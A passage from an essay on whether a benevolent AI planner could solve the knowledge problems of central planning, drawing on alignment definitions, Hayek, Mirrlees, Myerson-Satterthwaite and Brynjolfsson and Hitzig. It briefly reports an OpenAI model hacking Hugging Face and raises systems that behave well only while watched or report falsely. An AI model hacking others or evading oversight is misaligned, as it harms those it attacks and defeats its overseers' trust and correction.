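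| Informed planner that counts half the damage | No | No | 278 |

Under Christiano's definition, the revenue-maximiser is misaligned even though it sets exactly the right tax. Under Berdoz and Wattenhofer's definition, it is aligned until the damage from smoke changes and its tax stays the same. The planner that does not know the factories' costs is aligned only in Christiano's sense. The planner facing the legal cap is aligned in both senses, yet it loses more than either of the other two.

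Solving alignment in Christiano's sense would give a planner the right motive, but the planner might still know very little. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's sense is far more ambitious, because achieving it would also solve most of the planner's knowledge problem. People who disagree about how much alignment would achieve may simply be using different definitions.

### Whose goals the system serves

Intent alignment also leaves open who the operator is. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, whatever it does to other people. They call it socially aligned if it pursues the goals of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. They classify Christiano's definition as largely direct alignment, since an operator may want something that harms others.

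In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network. It works, but it also makes politics much more polarised. If Mark knows this and carries on, the system is doing what he wants, and only social alignment has failed. If the polarisation dismays him, the system behaves in the same way, but direct alignment has failed as well, because he gave it too narrow a goal.

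An AI that is faithful to its operator is thus only as benevolent as the operator. If the owner of the town's factories put such an AI in charge of emissions, it would emit 100 tonnes without a tax, causing a loss of 2,500. With a tax of $50 a tonne, it would cut emissions to 50 tonnes because the owner would now want that. Direct alignment doesn't remove the need for the tax, but it means the tax will work on the owner's AI as it would on the owner. Korinek and Balwit likewise conclude that social alignment generally requires outside intervention through laws, social norms, markets and the design of technology.

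Inside government, direct alignment would solve some public choice problems but not others. Korinek and Balwit note that economists usually take an agent's goals as given and design incentives around them, whereas AI developers try to choose the goals themselves. If an AI aligned with the council ran the street-cleaning bureau, it would tell the council that a kilometre costs $60. The council would then order 40 kilometres and get its $800 back. The waste in Niskanen's model arises because the agency's goals differ from the council's, and direct alignment removes that difference.

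Alignment would not help with Nordhaus's politicians. An AI aligned with a government that wants to be re-elected would help it time the next boom for the election. A faithful AI could also make Leviathan worse by finding out what each tonne of smoke saved the factories and charging just under that amount for it. The government would then collect nearly $5,000 instead of $2,500, the factories would go back to emitting 100 tonnes, and the loss would rise from zero to $2,500.

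Korinek and Balwit accept that if the operator is a true altruist who gives everyone's welfare its proper weight, direct alignment is enough to produce social alignment. But they warn that if the altruist is mistaken about society's preferences and no democratic process corrects the mistake, the altruist becomes a dictator despite good intentions.

### What faithful AI does to power

Another worry is that intent-aligned AI would concentrate power. Rulers today depend on soldiers, tax collectors and clerks, any of whom may refuse an order. An AI that always tried to do what its operator wanted would not refuse. If such systems could do most of the work of governing and fighting, whoever operated them would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

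A benevolent first operator would protect people only temporarily, because power may change what operators want and someone else will eventually take over. The danger from misaligned AI would largely pass once people learned to align their systems, but a faithful AI would remain dangerous in the wrong hands for as long as it was in use.

One reply is that several operators could keep each other in check. This would help prevent a single global ruler, but the rivals might go to war, and it would not protect people from the operator they live under. Another reply is that the law could restrict who may use the most capable systems and for what purpose. But if a leader ignored the law, a system aligned with that leader would not resist, and other people would have to enforce the law without its help.

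A more radical proposal is to build AI that follows certain public norms even when its operator objects. Such a system would not be fully intent-aligned, and its benevolence would depend on whoever wrote the norms. Its resistance to misuse could also make it hard to correct if the norms were wrong. The argument about power shows that aligning an AI with its operator does not by itself produce a benevolent planner, and may remove some of the obstacles that restrain a bad one. It does not show that intent alignment is undesirable, since a system that pursues goals nobody chose may be worse.

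### Whether anyone would build an impartial planner

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that building an AI to serve everybody equally is politically infeasible. Even if an impartially benevolent AI planner were technically possible, they write, building one would conflict with the incentives of every developer with a realistic chance of doing so. Companies with a public-spirited mission still have to raise money from investors and obey the governments of the countries where they are based. They think the more likely result is a "tyranny of creator values".

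This is a public choice argument applied to AI developers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ask AI researchers to stop designing for an imaginary developer, just as Buchanan asked economists to stop advising an imaginary despot. They propose aligning each kind of AI system with norms negotiated by the people it affects. For example, a self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and an assistant would mainly serve its user but refuse to harm others. Like Wicksell's voting rule, this approach does not require any party to be unusually benevolent, because the aim is to find rules from which largely self-interested parties can all benefit.

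Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' claim about incentives seems right about a planner that would give a developer's own investors and government no special weight. It is a less convincing reason to expect no social alignment at all, because, as they observe, developers already train assistants on human judgments of whether an answer is harmless and truthful as well as helpful. Companies evidently see some advantage in systems that take some account of people other than the customer. A government could also require more of this than the market rewards, although that raises the question of the government's own motives.

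Negotiated norms have a similar weakness. People are most likely to agree when everyone gains, but a polluter may do better without an agreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that disagreement is most dangerous when an AI system does serious harm to outsiders. They conclude that fair agreements need suitable political institutions as well as technical work. Their approach therefore depends less on people having good motives, but somebody has to create and maintain those institutions.

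### A machine that shares a goal it does not know

Even a system with exactly the right motive has to find out what people want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described this situation mathematically in 2016, in what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a machine play together and receive the same payoff, but only the person knows what the payoff depends on. The machine starts with probabilities for what that might be and revises them as it watches the person act or asks questions.

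Suppose the right fruit is worth 10 to the person and the wrong fruit is worth nothing. The machine assigns a 60% probability to the person preferring apples. If it buys apples without asking, the expected value is 6. If it asks first and the person's annoyance reduces the value by 1, the value of asking is 9, so the machine should ask. If it were already 95% sure, buying apples without asking would have an expected value of 9.5, so it should not ask. Christiano's aligned assistant likewise weighs how much the choice matters, how sure it already is, and how annoying the question would be.

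An assistance game is a formal case of benevolence without omniscience. The machine's V is the person's payoff, but s does not reveal what that payoff is. The machine has a reason to ask questions only because it is both well-motivated and uncertain. The person has no reason to mislead it, because both receive the same payoff. If the machine served a whole town, however, factories could gain by exaggerating their costs to it.

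The machine also needs a theory of how people's choices reflect their preferences. Many systems assume that people usually choose what they like best but sometimes make mistakes at random. In the version that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe, the probability of choosing an option c is:

> P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

E[U(c)] is the expected value of option c to the person, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero, choices are random, and as β grows, the person comes closer to always choosing the better option. If β is 1 and oranges are worth 1 more than apples, the person will choose oranges about 73% of the time. The same is true if β is ½ and oranges are worth 2 more. The machine therefore cannot distinguish a careful person with a mild preference from a careless one with a strong preference from those choices alone.

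Real mistakes also follow patterns. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, how someone presents a choice can change the answer, and people misjudge small and large probabilities. They cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even a machine that favours simple explanations may be unable to rule out that people are systematically trying to get what they do not want. Watching more choices of the same kind would not settle the matter. The machine needs some assumption about human error, and it cannot work out from its motives which assumption is correct.

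Learning what people want therefore takes both alignment, to make a machine willing to find out and to change course afterwards, and knowledge, to work out the answer. It can be hard to tell from outside which is missing, since a machine that has misjudged its user's tastes and a machine whose goal is simply to buy apples will both buy apples. The difference should appear when the user says, "I prefer oranges." The first machine will switch to oranges, but the second will keep buying apples unless it has some other reason to please the user.

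That test has limits, because a system might switch only while someone is watching. Korinek and Balwit also doubt that the parts of the problem can be cleanly separated in practice. They divide delegation into working out what the principal wants, conveying it to the system, and getting the system to act on it. When a system learns goals by observing people, the first two happen together. A mistaken belief about what people want can then become part of the system's goal during training, which turns a knowledge problem into an alignment problem.

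### Judging motives from behaviour

Economists testing the Leviathan model, which assumes that governments are greedy, found that benevolent and greedy governments could produce the same tax data. People who evaluate AI systems face a similar difficulty. As far as Berdoz and Wattenhofer know, every existing measure of alignment works after the fact. Evaluators test a system, sometimes by trying to provoke bad behaviour, and call it aligned if none appears. Berdoz and Wattenhofer consider this inadequate for a system that would govern, because a single bad action could outweigh the benefits of all its good ones.

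In 2026 an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Assuming OpenAI did not want this, the hack was a failure of direct alignment. One incident does not show how often such failures occur, but it is a reason not to assume that developers can reliably give an AI system even their own goals, let alone society's. An economist who asks what a benevolent AI planner could achieve is therefore assuming its benevolence for the sake of argument, as textbooks do for the social planner.

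## Why good motives do not give a planner the facts

A planner may want exactly what the welfare function measures and still choose badly, because other people hold most of the facts it needs. Suppose a planner sends coal to a country's towns each winter and cares only about keeping people warm. Perhaps nobody has counted the coal already in the towns' sheds. A stoker may be able to judge from the sound of a boiler how much coal it will burn in a cold week, but be unable to explain how. Each mayor knows roughly how much her town needs and has reason to ask for more. If the planner promises to make up any shortage, householders may stop storing coal, so last winter's figures will no longer predict this winter's demand.

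The planner can send somebody to count the uncounted coal, but counting does much less to solve the other problems. The stoker cannot pass on what he knows, the mayors would rather not share what they know, and there is no record of how householders behave under a promise that nobody has made before.

### Lange's reply to Mises

Mises argued against socialism that if the state owned all the machines and materials, there would be no market in them and so no prices, and planners could not tell which use of them was worth more. His argument started a long dispute about what planners could know. In a dissertation on the dispute, Dahdah sorts the socialist replies into two kinds. Some economists proposed to write down equations for the whole economy and solve them for the right prices and quantities. Others proposed to find the prices by trial and error.

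Lange (1936), in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, discussed setting prices by trial and error. Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange* outlines a scheme in which the government would own the major industries and a central planning board would set prices. Managers would take those prices as given and follow rules for choosing output. The board would then raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything in surplus.

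Suppose buyers want 100 − p tonnes of coal at a price of p dollars, and the mines will supply p tonnes. The board knows neither fact. It tries $30 and finds that buyers want 70 tonnes while the mines offer only 30. If it adds a dollar for every four tonnes of shortage, it will try $40 next, then $45, then $47.50, and so approach $50, where buyers want what the mines supply. The board can do this without learning what coal is worth to anyone. Lange therefore did not assume an omniscient planner, and his proposal is harder to attack than a plan that sets every quantity from the centre.

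### Hayek's argument

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) began by granting that in the textbook case, where one mind knows everyone's preferences and all the available means, the best use of those means follows by logic alone. Mathematical economists had already worked out the conditions that the best use must satisfy. The rate at which one good can replace another must be the same in every use, just as the next sack of grain had to be worth the same to Ann and to Bob.

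Hayek then denied that any single mind ever has this information. He conceded that experts may well hold the best scientific knowledge, but much useful knowledge is not scientific, and he called it knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One person knows of a machine that stands idle half the day. A shipper earns his living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which opportunities are open this week. He thought economists undervalued such people because their theories treated this knowledge as freely available to everybody.

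If nothing ever changed, a planner could perhaps collect all the facts just once. But Hayek argued that economic problems arise only because things change. He said that national totals look steady from month to month because people keep making small adjustments, as when one supplier steps in the moment another fails to deliver. Even a large mechanised plant depends on being able to buy roof tiles and stationery at short notice.

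Statistics do not solve the problem, in his view, because statisticians have to group together things that differ in place or quality, and those differences may determine what someone should do. Suppose the planning board sets one price for coal, p dollars a tonne, in two towns that are too far apart to trade. Buyers want 120 − p tonnes in the northern town and 80 − p in the southern town, and the mines near each town supply p tonnes. At $50, total demand and total supply are both 100 tonnes, so the board's totals balance. Yet the north is 20 tonnes short, and the south has 20 tonnes that nobody will buy.

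Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" has to make the decision, and that he needs to know surprisingly little about the rest of the economy. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises. People who use tin then economise on it, and others start producing substitutes. Hardly any of them know what caused the rise, and they don't need to. They need to know only that tin has become scarcer relative to other things, which they can learn from the price.

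Much of this is compatible with Lange's scheme, which also relies on prices and lets managers choose their own output. The speed of change and the amount of local detail count against the scheme. In the coal example, the board needs several rounds to get near $50, and demand may have changed by then. The board could set separate prices for the two towns, but it would first have to notice that they differ, and the same is true for every grade of coal and every delivery date. Traders who set their own prices can respond to such differences as they meet them. Hayek gave good reasons to expect a loss from central pricing, but he admitted that markets do not adjust perfectly either, and he did not estimate how large the loss would be.

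### Solving the equations and finding the numbers

Economists sometimes treated planning as a problem of calculation. A socialist economy must satisfy equations of the same form as a market economy's, so it seemed that a planner could solve them directly. According to *The Unjustified Shift in the Debate Toward Statics* (2014), critics of socialism first pointed out this similarity, and socialists later used it to avoid the harder question of how planners would get the information the equations require.

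A faster computer helps with the calculation, and it could let a planning board revise its prices more often if reports from mines and shops arrived just as fast. But it cannot supply numbers that nobody has sent in. The planner that taxed smoke had only a line of algebra to do, and it still set the wrong rate because it did not know the factories' costs.

Hayek found the same confusion in Joseph Schumpeter, one of the best-known economists of the day. Schumpeter had written that when consumers value the goods they buy, they automatically value the machines and materials that go into them. Hayek replied that the value of a machine also depends on how many there are and what else they can make. Someone who knew all those facts could deduce its value, but in a real economy the consumer knows some of them and the engineer knows others, so nobody can deduce it.

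Hayek's examples cover two problems. The owner of an idle machine could report it in a sentence, so the planner lacks only that report. A good estate agent's sense of which house will suit which family is much harder to put into words. Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, distinguishes such knowledge from facts that people hide for their own gain. He writes about software companies, where a developer may know that a system keeps users' data for 72 hours after they delete it, but see this as a technical compromise and not think to mention it. The managers who would care about privacy do not know to ask. Nobody is hiding anything, so a bonus for honesty would not help. Better instruments and records may turn some of this knowledge into data, but the planner will have to leave decisions that depend on the rest to the people who have it.

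### Why the able would pass as less able

Private information is different, because the person who has it could easily report it but may gain by reporting something else. In *On Bayesian Incentive Compatible Mechanisms*, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet note that people may be able to distort what they reveal in ways that nobody can punish. For example, a mayor who asks for too much coal can say she expected a colder winter.

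Mirrlees (1971), in *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation*, showed how much missing information matters for a government that wants to reduce inequality. In his model, everyone has the same tastes, but some people produce more in an hour than others. The government's only aim is to maximise welfare, but it cannot observe people's ability directly, so it taxes them according to what they earn.

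An illustrative example with two people shows the difficulty. Carl can produce $100 worth of goods in a full day, and Dora can produce $200. If a person consumes x dollars and works a fraction y of the day, their well-being is log x + log(1 − y), and W is the sum for the two of them. With full information, the planner would give both the same consumption, because at equal consumption the next dollar is worth the same to each. It would ask Dora to work longer, because her time produces more. Under the best plan, Carl works a quarter of the day and Dora works five-eighths. Together they produce $150, and each consumes $75.

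Dora is worse off than Carl under this plan, since she consumes the same and works two and a half times as long. But if the planner sees only earnings, she can earn the same $25 as Carl in an eighth of a day, stop work and still collect $75. Together they would then produce $50 while the planner owed them $150, so the plan would fail.

To prevent this, the planner has to give Dora a reason to earn more. The best it can do is offer a choice of either earning about $36 and consuming $52 or earning about $108 and consuming $92. Carl takes the lower offer. Dora could earn the $36 in 18% of a day, so she finds the two offers equally good and is willing to take the higher one.

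| | Carl works | Carl consumes | Dora works | Dora consumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 50% of the day | $50 | 50% of the day | $100 |
| Best tax on earnings | 36% | $52 | 54% | $92 |
| Full information | 25% | $75 | 62.5% | $75 |

Compared with no tax, the best tax on earnings raises W by only about half as much as full information would allow. A more caring planner could not do better, because this one already cares only about W. *On the Specification of Models of Optimum Income Taxation* explains that the problem is second-best because people choose how much to work at the tax rates they face.

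The gap was also wide when Mirrlees calculated it for a whole population. In one case, the full-information plan would give everybody 0.19 units of consumption. Under the best income tax, someone a tenth of the way up the range of ability would consume 0.10 units and someone near the top 0.38. The tax on an extra dollar of earnings was only 16% to 26% at the incomes he listed. Mirrlees said he had expected his analysis to support high tax rates, but he concluded that income tax reduces inequality much less effectively than people had often thought.

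Mirrlees also pointed out that a tax on both earnings and hours could reach the full optimum in his model. Someone who earned $25 in an eighth of a day would reveal that she could earn $200 in a full day. He doubted that such a tax was fully practicable, and workers would have a reason to overstate their hours. Still, the example shows that observing one more fact can greatly improve what a planner achieves, even when the planner's motives are already perfect.

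### How much private information costs in a simple trade

A planner who doesn't care about inequality can run into the same difficulty. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied one seller who owns an object and one buyer who might want it. The object is worth c to the seller and v to the buyer, and each knows only their own value. In their main example, c and v are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

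Trade adds to welfare whenever v is greater than c. Call the difference z. For the difference to be z, v must lie somewhere between z and 1, so larger differences are less likely, in proportion to 1 − z. If the two trade every time they should, and occasions without trade count as zero, the average gain is:

> ∫₀¹ z(1 − z) dz = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6

The buyer has reason to understate v to get a lower price, and the seller has reason to overstate c, so a scheme must reward them to keep them honest. Under efficient trade, a buyer with value v trades with probability v, since that is the probability that c is below v. A buyer with a slightly higher value, v + h, could claim that her value was v. She would then pay the same and trade equally often, but each trade would be worth h more to her. She will therefore lie unless honesty gives her an expected gain at least hv larger than that of a buyer whose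 value really is v. Summing these differences from a value of zero up to v shows that a buyer with value v must expect to gain at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers.

The same reasoning applies to the seller, who trades with probability 1 − c and must expect to gain at least (1 − c)²/2, which also averages 1/6. Honest reporting therefore requires the buyer and seller to gain 1/3 in total on average, but their trade creates only 1/6, so somebody else has to supply the remaining 1/6.

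A planner with money to spend could do it by charging the buyer c and paying the seller v whenever v is above c. If v is 0.8 and c is 0.5, the buyer pays 0.5, the seller gets 0.8 and the planner adds 0.3. Neither the buyer nor the seller can get a better price by lying, because the price each faces depends only on what the other reports. But the planner pays out the whole gain from every trade, which costs it 1/6 on average.

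Without a subsidy, the planner must give up some worthwhile trades. Suppose it allows trade only when v exceeds c by at least k. That makes the rewards for honesty smaller, and by the same steps as before they now come to (1 − k)³/3 for the two people together. The trades that remain create an average gain of (1 − k)²(1 + 2k)/6. The scheme pays for itself when the two amounts are equal, which happens when 2(1 − k) = 1 + 2k, or k = 1/4. The average gain is then:

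> ∫ z(1 − z) dz, from 1/4 to 1, = 1/6 − 5/192 = 9/64

This is about 84% of the 1/6 that full information would allow. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other voluntary scheme without a subsidy does better in this example. They only had to compare schemes in which people tell the truth, because such a scheme can reproduce the result of any other way of bargaining. Any set of rules leads the buyer and the seller to act in a way that depends on v and c, so an honest coordinator could ask for v and c and then make the same moves for them. If either could gain by lying to the coordinator, that person would not have been making the best moves in the original bargaining.

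One familiar kind of haggling attains the 84%. The two people name prices at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In an equilibrium that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found, a seller whose cost is 0.3 asks for 0.45, and a buyer whose value is 0.5 offers about 0.42. They don't trade, although a trade would have made them better off by 0.2 in total.

The loss could be larger or smaller in other circumstances. If somebody fixes the price at 1/2, the pair trade a quarter of the time and gain an average of 1/2 when they do, so they get 1/8 on average overall, or 75% of what is possible. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that private information destroys at most half the potential gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, found that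 two people can trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough or if their wealth affects their choices enough. Several earlier results listed in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* show that trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows.

### When power can stand in for knowledge

The result depends on people being free to stay out. In *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (1979), d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet studied the problem without that requirement. According to Myerson and Satterthwaite, the paper showed that a planner can get honest reports and an efficient outcome without outside subsidy, but some people may expect to do worse than if they had stayed out.

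In the buyer and seller example, the planner could run the subsidised scheme and charge each person a fee of 1/12 in advance. The fee is the same whatever they report, so it gives them no new reason to lie, and the two fees together cover the average subsidy of 1/6. Every worthwhile trade then takes place. But a buyer with value v expects to gain v²/2 from the scheme, which is less than the fee if v is below about 0.41. Such a buyer would refuse to take part if she could, as would a seller whose cost is above about 0.59, and without their fees the planner could not pay everyone else.

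D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's method also balances the budget every time, not just on average. Here, the buyer would pay the seller 1/4 + (v² − c²)/2 whether or not they traded. (If this is negative, the seller pays the buyer.) The expected gains are the same as with the fees. A planner that can compel people to take part can therefore reach the full 1/6 without knowing v or c beforehand.

Compulsion would be unnecessary if people could sign up before they learned how much they valued the object. The buyer and the seller would then each expect to gain 1/12 overall, so both would agree. They refuse only once they know they are likely to lose.

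Power makes up for only part of the missing knowledge. The planner still needs to know how likely each value and cost is, and the buyer and the seller must hold suitable beliefs about each other. Each does best by reporting honestly only if they expect the other to be honest. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet recalled that if truth-telling must be best whatever the others do, the central agency will generally have trouble balancing its budget. In *Balanced Bayesian Mechanisms*, d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet further examined which beliefs allow both honest reporting and a balanced budget.

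The planner cannot achieve the first-best with the income tax either, even though Carl and Dora are compelled to pay it. In the trading example, the planner can reward honesty without lowering welfare because a dollar counts the same in W whoever holds it. But rewarding Dora lowers welfare because a dollar is worth more to Carl, who consumes less.

### How people respond to the policy itself

A planner with complete and honest records of how people behaved in the past may still predict their response to a new policy badly. Robert Lucas made this argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) against the large statistical models that economists used to advise governments. Many of those models seemed to show that a country could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Lucas objected that the equations summarise people's decisions, which depend partly on what they expect.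 If a new policy changes those expectations, people will decide differently, and the old equations will no longer hold.

Household spending is one of his examples. Suppose households spend 90 cents of each dollar of income that they expect to last, but hardly change their spending when they get a windfall. If lasting changes account for a third of the variation in income, the planner will see spending rise by about 30 cents for each extra dollar, because 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3. The planner wants people to spend $30 million more a year, so it introduces a permanent allowance of $100 million a year. Once households realise that the allowance is permanent, they spend $90 million of it a year, three times what the planner intended.

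The 30-cent figure accurately described the past, and it would have kept giving good forecasts if the planner had changed nothing. Lucas accepted that the models of his day forecast well over short periods, but he argued that this was no evidence that they could compare policies. He noticed that forecasters kept re-estimating their equations, which they would not have needed to do if the underlying relationships were fixed. He thought these relationships drifted partly because people were adjusting to new circumstances, usually slowly. A planner that makes small or brief changes may therefore make only small errors by using the old figures.

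To correct its mistake, the planner needed to know why households spend what they do, so that it could predict how they would use an income that lasts. More records of the same kind would not have given it that knowledge. A trial might have helped, but households that knew the allowance would stop after a year would have treated it as a windfall and spent little of it.

Even if Dora completely trusted an AI system that set her taxes, she would still be better off pretending to be less able under the full-information plan, because trusting a planner does not change what people gain by misreporting to it.

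## How far AI could supply the planner's knowledge

Suppose an AI system reads the factories' engineering records and correctly predicts nine times out of ten whether cutting smoke will be expensive or cheap. Without the forecast, the planner charged $50 a tonne and lost 100 on average. With it, the planner should charge $58 when the system predicts high costs and $42 when it predicts low ones, and the average loss falls to 36.

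This gain comes from the system's data and its skill at prediction. A misaligned system could make the same forecast from the same records, and so could one working for a government that counts only half the damage. Even with a perfect forecast, that government would lose about 289 on average, because it would aim for the wrong amount of smoke. An honest system still has to know the answer, but alignment does affect whether people can rely on what a system tells them, since a system with other goals may know the answer and report a false one.

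If the planner that shipped coal to towns had a good forecast of each town's needs, the mayors would have less room to exaggerate. The stoker's unspoken skill would be harder for AI to supply, and Hayek's argument rests largely on that kind of knowledge.

### When headquarters can learn what its managers know

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI able to do all the cognitive work people do would weaken Hayek's argument. They base this on a model of a firm with a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. The model belongs to the property-rights theory of the firm, which starts from the fact that no contract can cover everything that might happen, so whoever owns an asset, such as a café's ovens, decides how to use it when something unforeseen comes up.

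The three parties first agree on who will own the equipment. Each then decides how much effort to put into things that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally they divide the earnings by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what its arrival adds across the six orders in which the three could join the business one at a time. The managers cannot work together without headquarters, so a manager who arrives before headquarters adds only what she can earn alone. This happens in three of the six orders. In one of the others, she joins headquarters before the other manager arrives, and in the remaining two she arrives last.

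Suppose an extra hour spent learning local tastes adds $60 to what her café earns with headquarters, but only $12 to what it would earn without headquarters. If she owns the ovens, the hour brings her a sixth of the $60 and half of the $12, or $16. (She also gets a third of whatever the hour adds when all three work together, but that amount is the same whoever owns the ovens.) If headquarters owns the ovens, she can earn nothing alone, but headquarters can run both cafés' ovens as one operation, which multiplies the $60 by some factor m. She gets a sixth of the result, which is more than $16 if m is above 1.6.

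More generally, let f be the fraction of the hour's value that she could keep without headquarters, here 0.2. Central ownership is better for the firm as a whole if:

> m > 1 + 3f

(Brynjolfsson and Hitzig write λ for m and α for f.) Central ownership can also be better when m is somewhat lower, because central ownership gives headquarters more reason to invest.

To bring in Hayek's argument, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suppose that an oven is useless without knowledge of the neighbourhood, and that only the local manager can hold that knowledge. Even if headquarters owns both ovens, one stands idle when it works with only the other's manager. The gain from joint operation therefore no longer affects a manager's return on an extra hour, which is now $10 under central ownership and $16 if she owns the oven. Headquarters has the same incentives either way, so the managers should own the ovens,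 however large m is.

AI changes this result if it can turn the manager's knowledge into something headquarters can own. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways it might do so: making existing records searchable, extracting experts' skills from records of their work (such as transcripts of their conversations with customers), and finding patterns that no person had noticed. They give the example of a shopkeeper who once knew better than any distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream. Walmart's headquarters can now learn that sort of thing from its sales data. Once headquarters can own the knowledge together with the oven, central ownership is again better whenever m exceeds 1 + 3f.

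Headquarters also has to be able to use what it receives. Suppose there are N cafés and headquarters can handle information about only K of them. If the cafés are alike, central ownership is better when:

> m > (N/K) × (1 + f(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and f still at 0.2, a headquarters that can handle 50 of them needs m above 2.4, while one that can handle all 100 needs m above only 1.2. AI raises K because a system can read hundreds or thousands of pages at once and look up relevant facts in very large databases. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that conscious human reasoning handles as little as 60 bits a second.

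Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions will stay local. AI systems can fail in rare situations that their training data hardly cover, and signals take minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to act on its own. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect technical obstacles like these to matter in a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves. Laws may also require a human decision, or people may prefer one, as they might for a judge or a therapist.

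In the model, the parties choose the ownership arrangement together and nobody lies. A real café manager who knows that headquarters wants to record her methods, and that she will lose bargaining power once it has them, has reason to withhold some of what she knows. AI can learn without her cooperation by watching what she does, but she may change her behavior if she notices. Turning unspoken skill into data can therefore create private information, because she now has reason to hide what she previously only found hard to explain.

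### Whether AI favours the centre

If Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are right, firms should grow larger, industries should become more concentrated and local managers should lose discretion. They find early signs of all three. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and its central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and now have more than 40%. Firms that invest heavily in information technology also tend to grow, though more in sales than in staff.

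Nearly all of this evidence concerns older technology. Concentration can also rise for other reasons, such as private equity funds buying small firms, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention. In their one example of an AI system making the decisions, Anthropic let a language model run a small shop, and it failed to make a profit. That trial took place in 2025 and is weak evidence about later systems. Walmart's history shows that a headquarters can take over decisions that once depended on local knowledge, but we can't infer from it how much further AI will extend this.

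Goldfarb replies in a published comment, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, that knowledge can also flow outwards from the centre. A café franchise often keeps its least explicit knowledge at headquarters, where people understand marketing and supply chains, while the local manager follows a manual. An AI system that captured the headquarters' skills could let a café owner forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for this, but think the centre will keep its advantage wherever local decisions depend heavily on one another.

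Goldfarb answers that coordination does not require a single owner. Platforms such as Shopify provide payments, logistics and analysis to many small sellers, who still make their own business decisions. He also cites an experiment in which individuals using AI did as well as teams without it on an innovation task. Both sides find support in Sam Altman's prediction of a one-person company worth a billion dollars. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig count it as centralisation because one person would control so much. Goldfarb thinks it could equally be radical decentralisation because that person would no longer need a large organisation.

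Which of them is right may depend on who has access to the best systems. Goldfarb expects AI to spread quickly, as the internet did, and notes that about 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024. He adds that competition between AI developers and open models would limit how much power any developer could gain. But even if most people can use some form of AI, they may not have access to the most capable systems, and a headquarters with better data could keep its lead even if everybody used the same model.

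A theoretical model also gives reason to doubt that one central system would learn best. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, compares a single AI system that pools all information with specialised systems that each pool information from one locality or topic. In the model, replacing the specialised systems with the single one makes people's long-run beliefs less accurate on at least one matter.

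Even if it were best for a firm to make every decision at headquarters, that would not settle whether central planning is best for a whole economy. Goldfarb has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about Hayek and socialism from this model. Walmart's planners know what labour, lorries and shelf space cost because they buy them in markets, and they learn that they have planned badly when customers go elsewhere. A planner that ran the whole economy would have to get both kinds of information in some other way. The model also measures how well an arrangement serves the firm's members, so a chain that gained the power to raise its prices might do better by that measure while W fell.

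### What the sceptics think would remain

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, Gmeiner and Harper ask whether AI could plan an economy, and they concede more to the planners than earlier critics did. They write that collecting data is far easier than it was in 1945 and that large optimisation problems are tractable with enough computing power. They also acknowledge that markets waste much, since about 40% of new consumer products fail and only half of new American firms survive for five years. They think markets still do better than past planners because firms that lose money close, so the waste does not last.

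Their main technical objection is that the data would not be reliable enough. Production has many stages, and a mistake about one affects decisions at the next. If a product passes through ten stages and the planner's record of each is independently right 98% of the time, all ten records are right only 82% of the time. Private firms make similar mistakes, but each does less damage. A planner's decisions also generate the data the system will use for its next decisions, so an early error can lead to more errors.

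Gmeiner and Harper also argue that a calculation problem would remain even if the information were perfect. Markets direct resources to whoever will pay most, which reveals what Gmeiner and Harper call the "highest and best use". A planner sets prices to serve goals it has already chosen, so those prices cannot show whether the goals were worth pursuing. Suppose a drug costing hundreds of thousands of dollars would give a dying patient two or three more months. A system designed to preserve life would supply it, while one designed to get the most health from each dollar would treat somebody else. Officials or programmers would have to settle a great many cases like this in advance.

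This argument is too strong as an objection to the textbook planner. A complete welfare function W already specifies how to weigh the patient's months against other uses of the money, and Hayek himself conceded the case of a planner with all the facts. The market's answer is not obviously right either, since a rich buyer can outbid a poor one who would benefit more. The argument works better as a point about knowledge. People show how much they want something by what they give up to get it, and a planner that abolished those choices would lose some of its best evidence about preferences. AI trained on past purchases could fill the gap for a while, but its data would become outdated as products and tastes changed.

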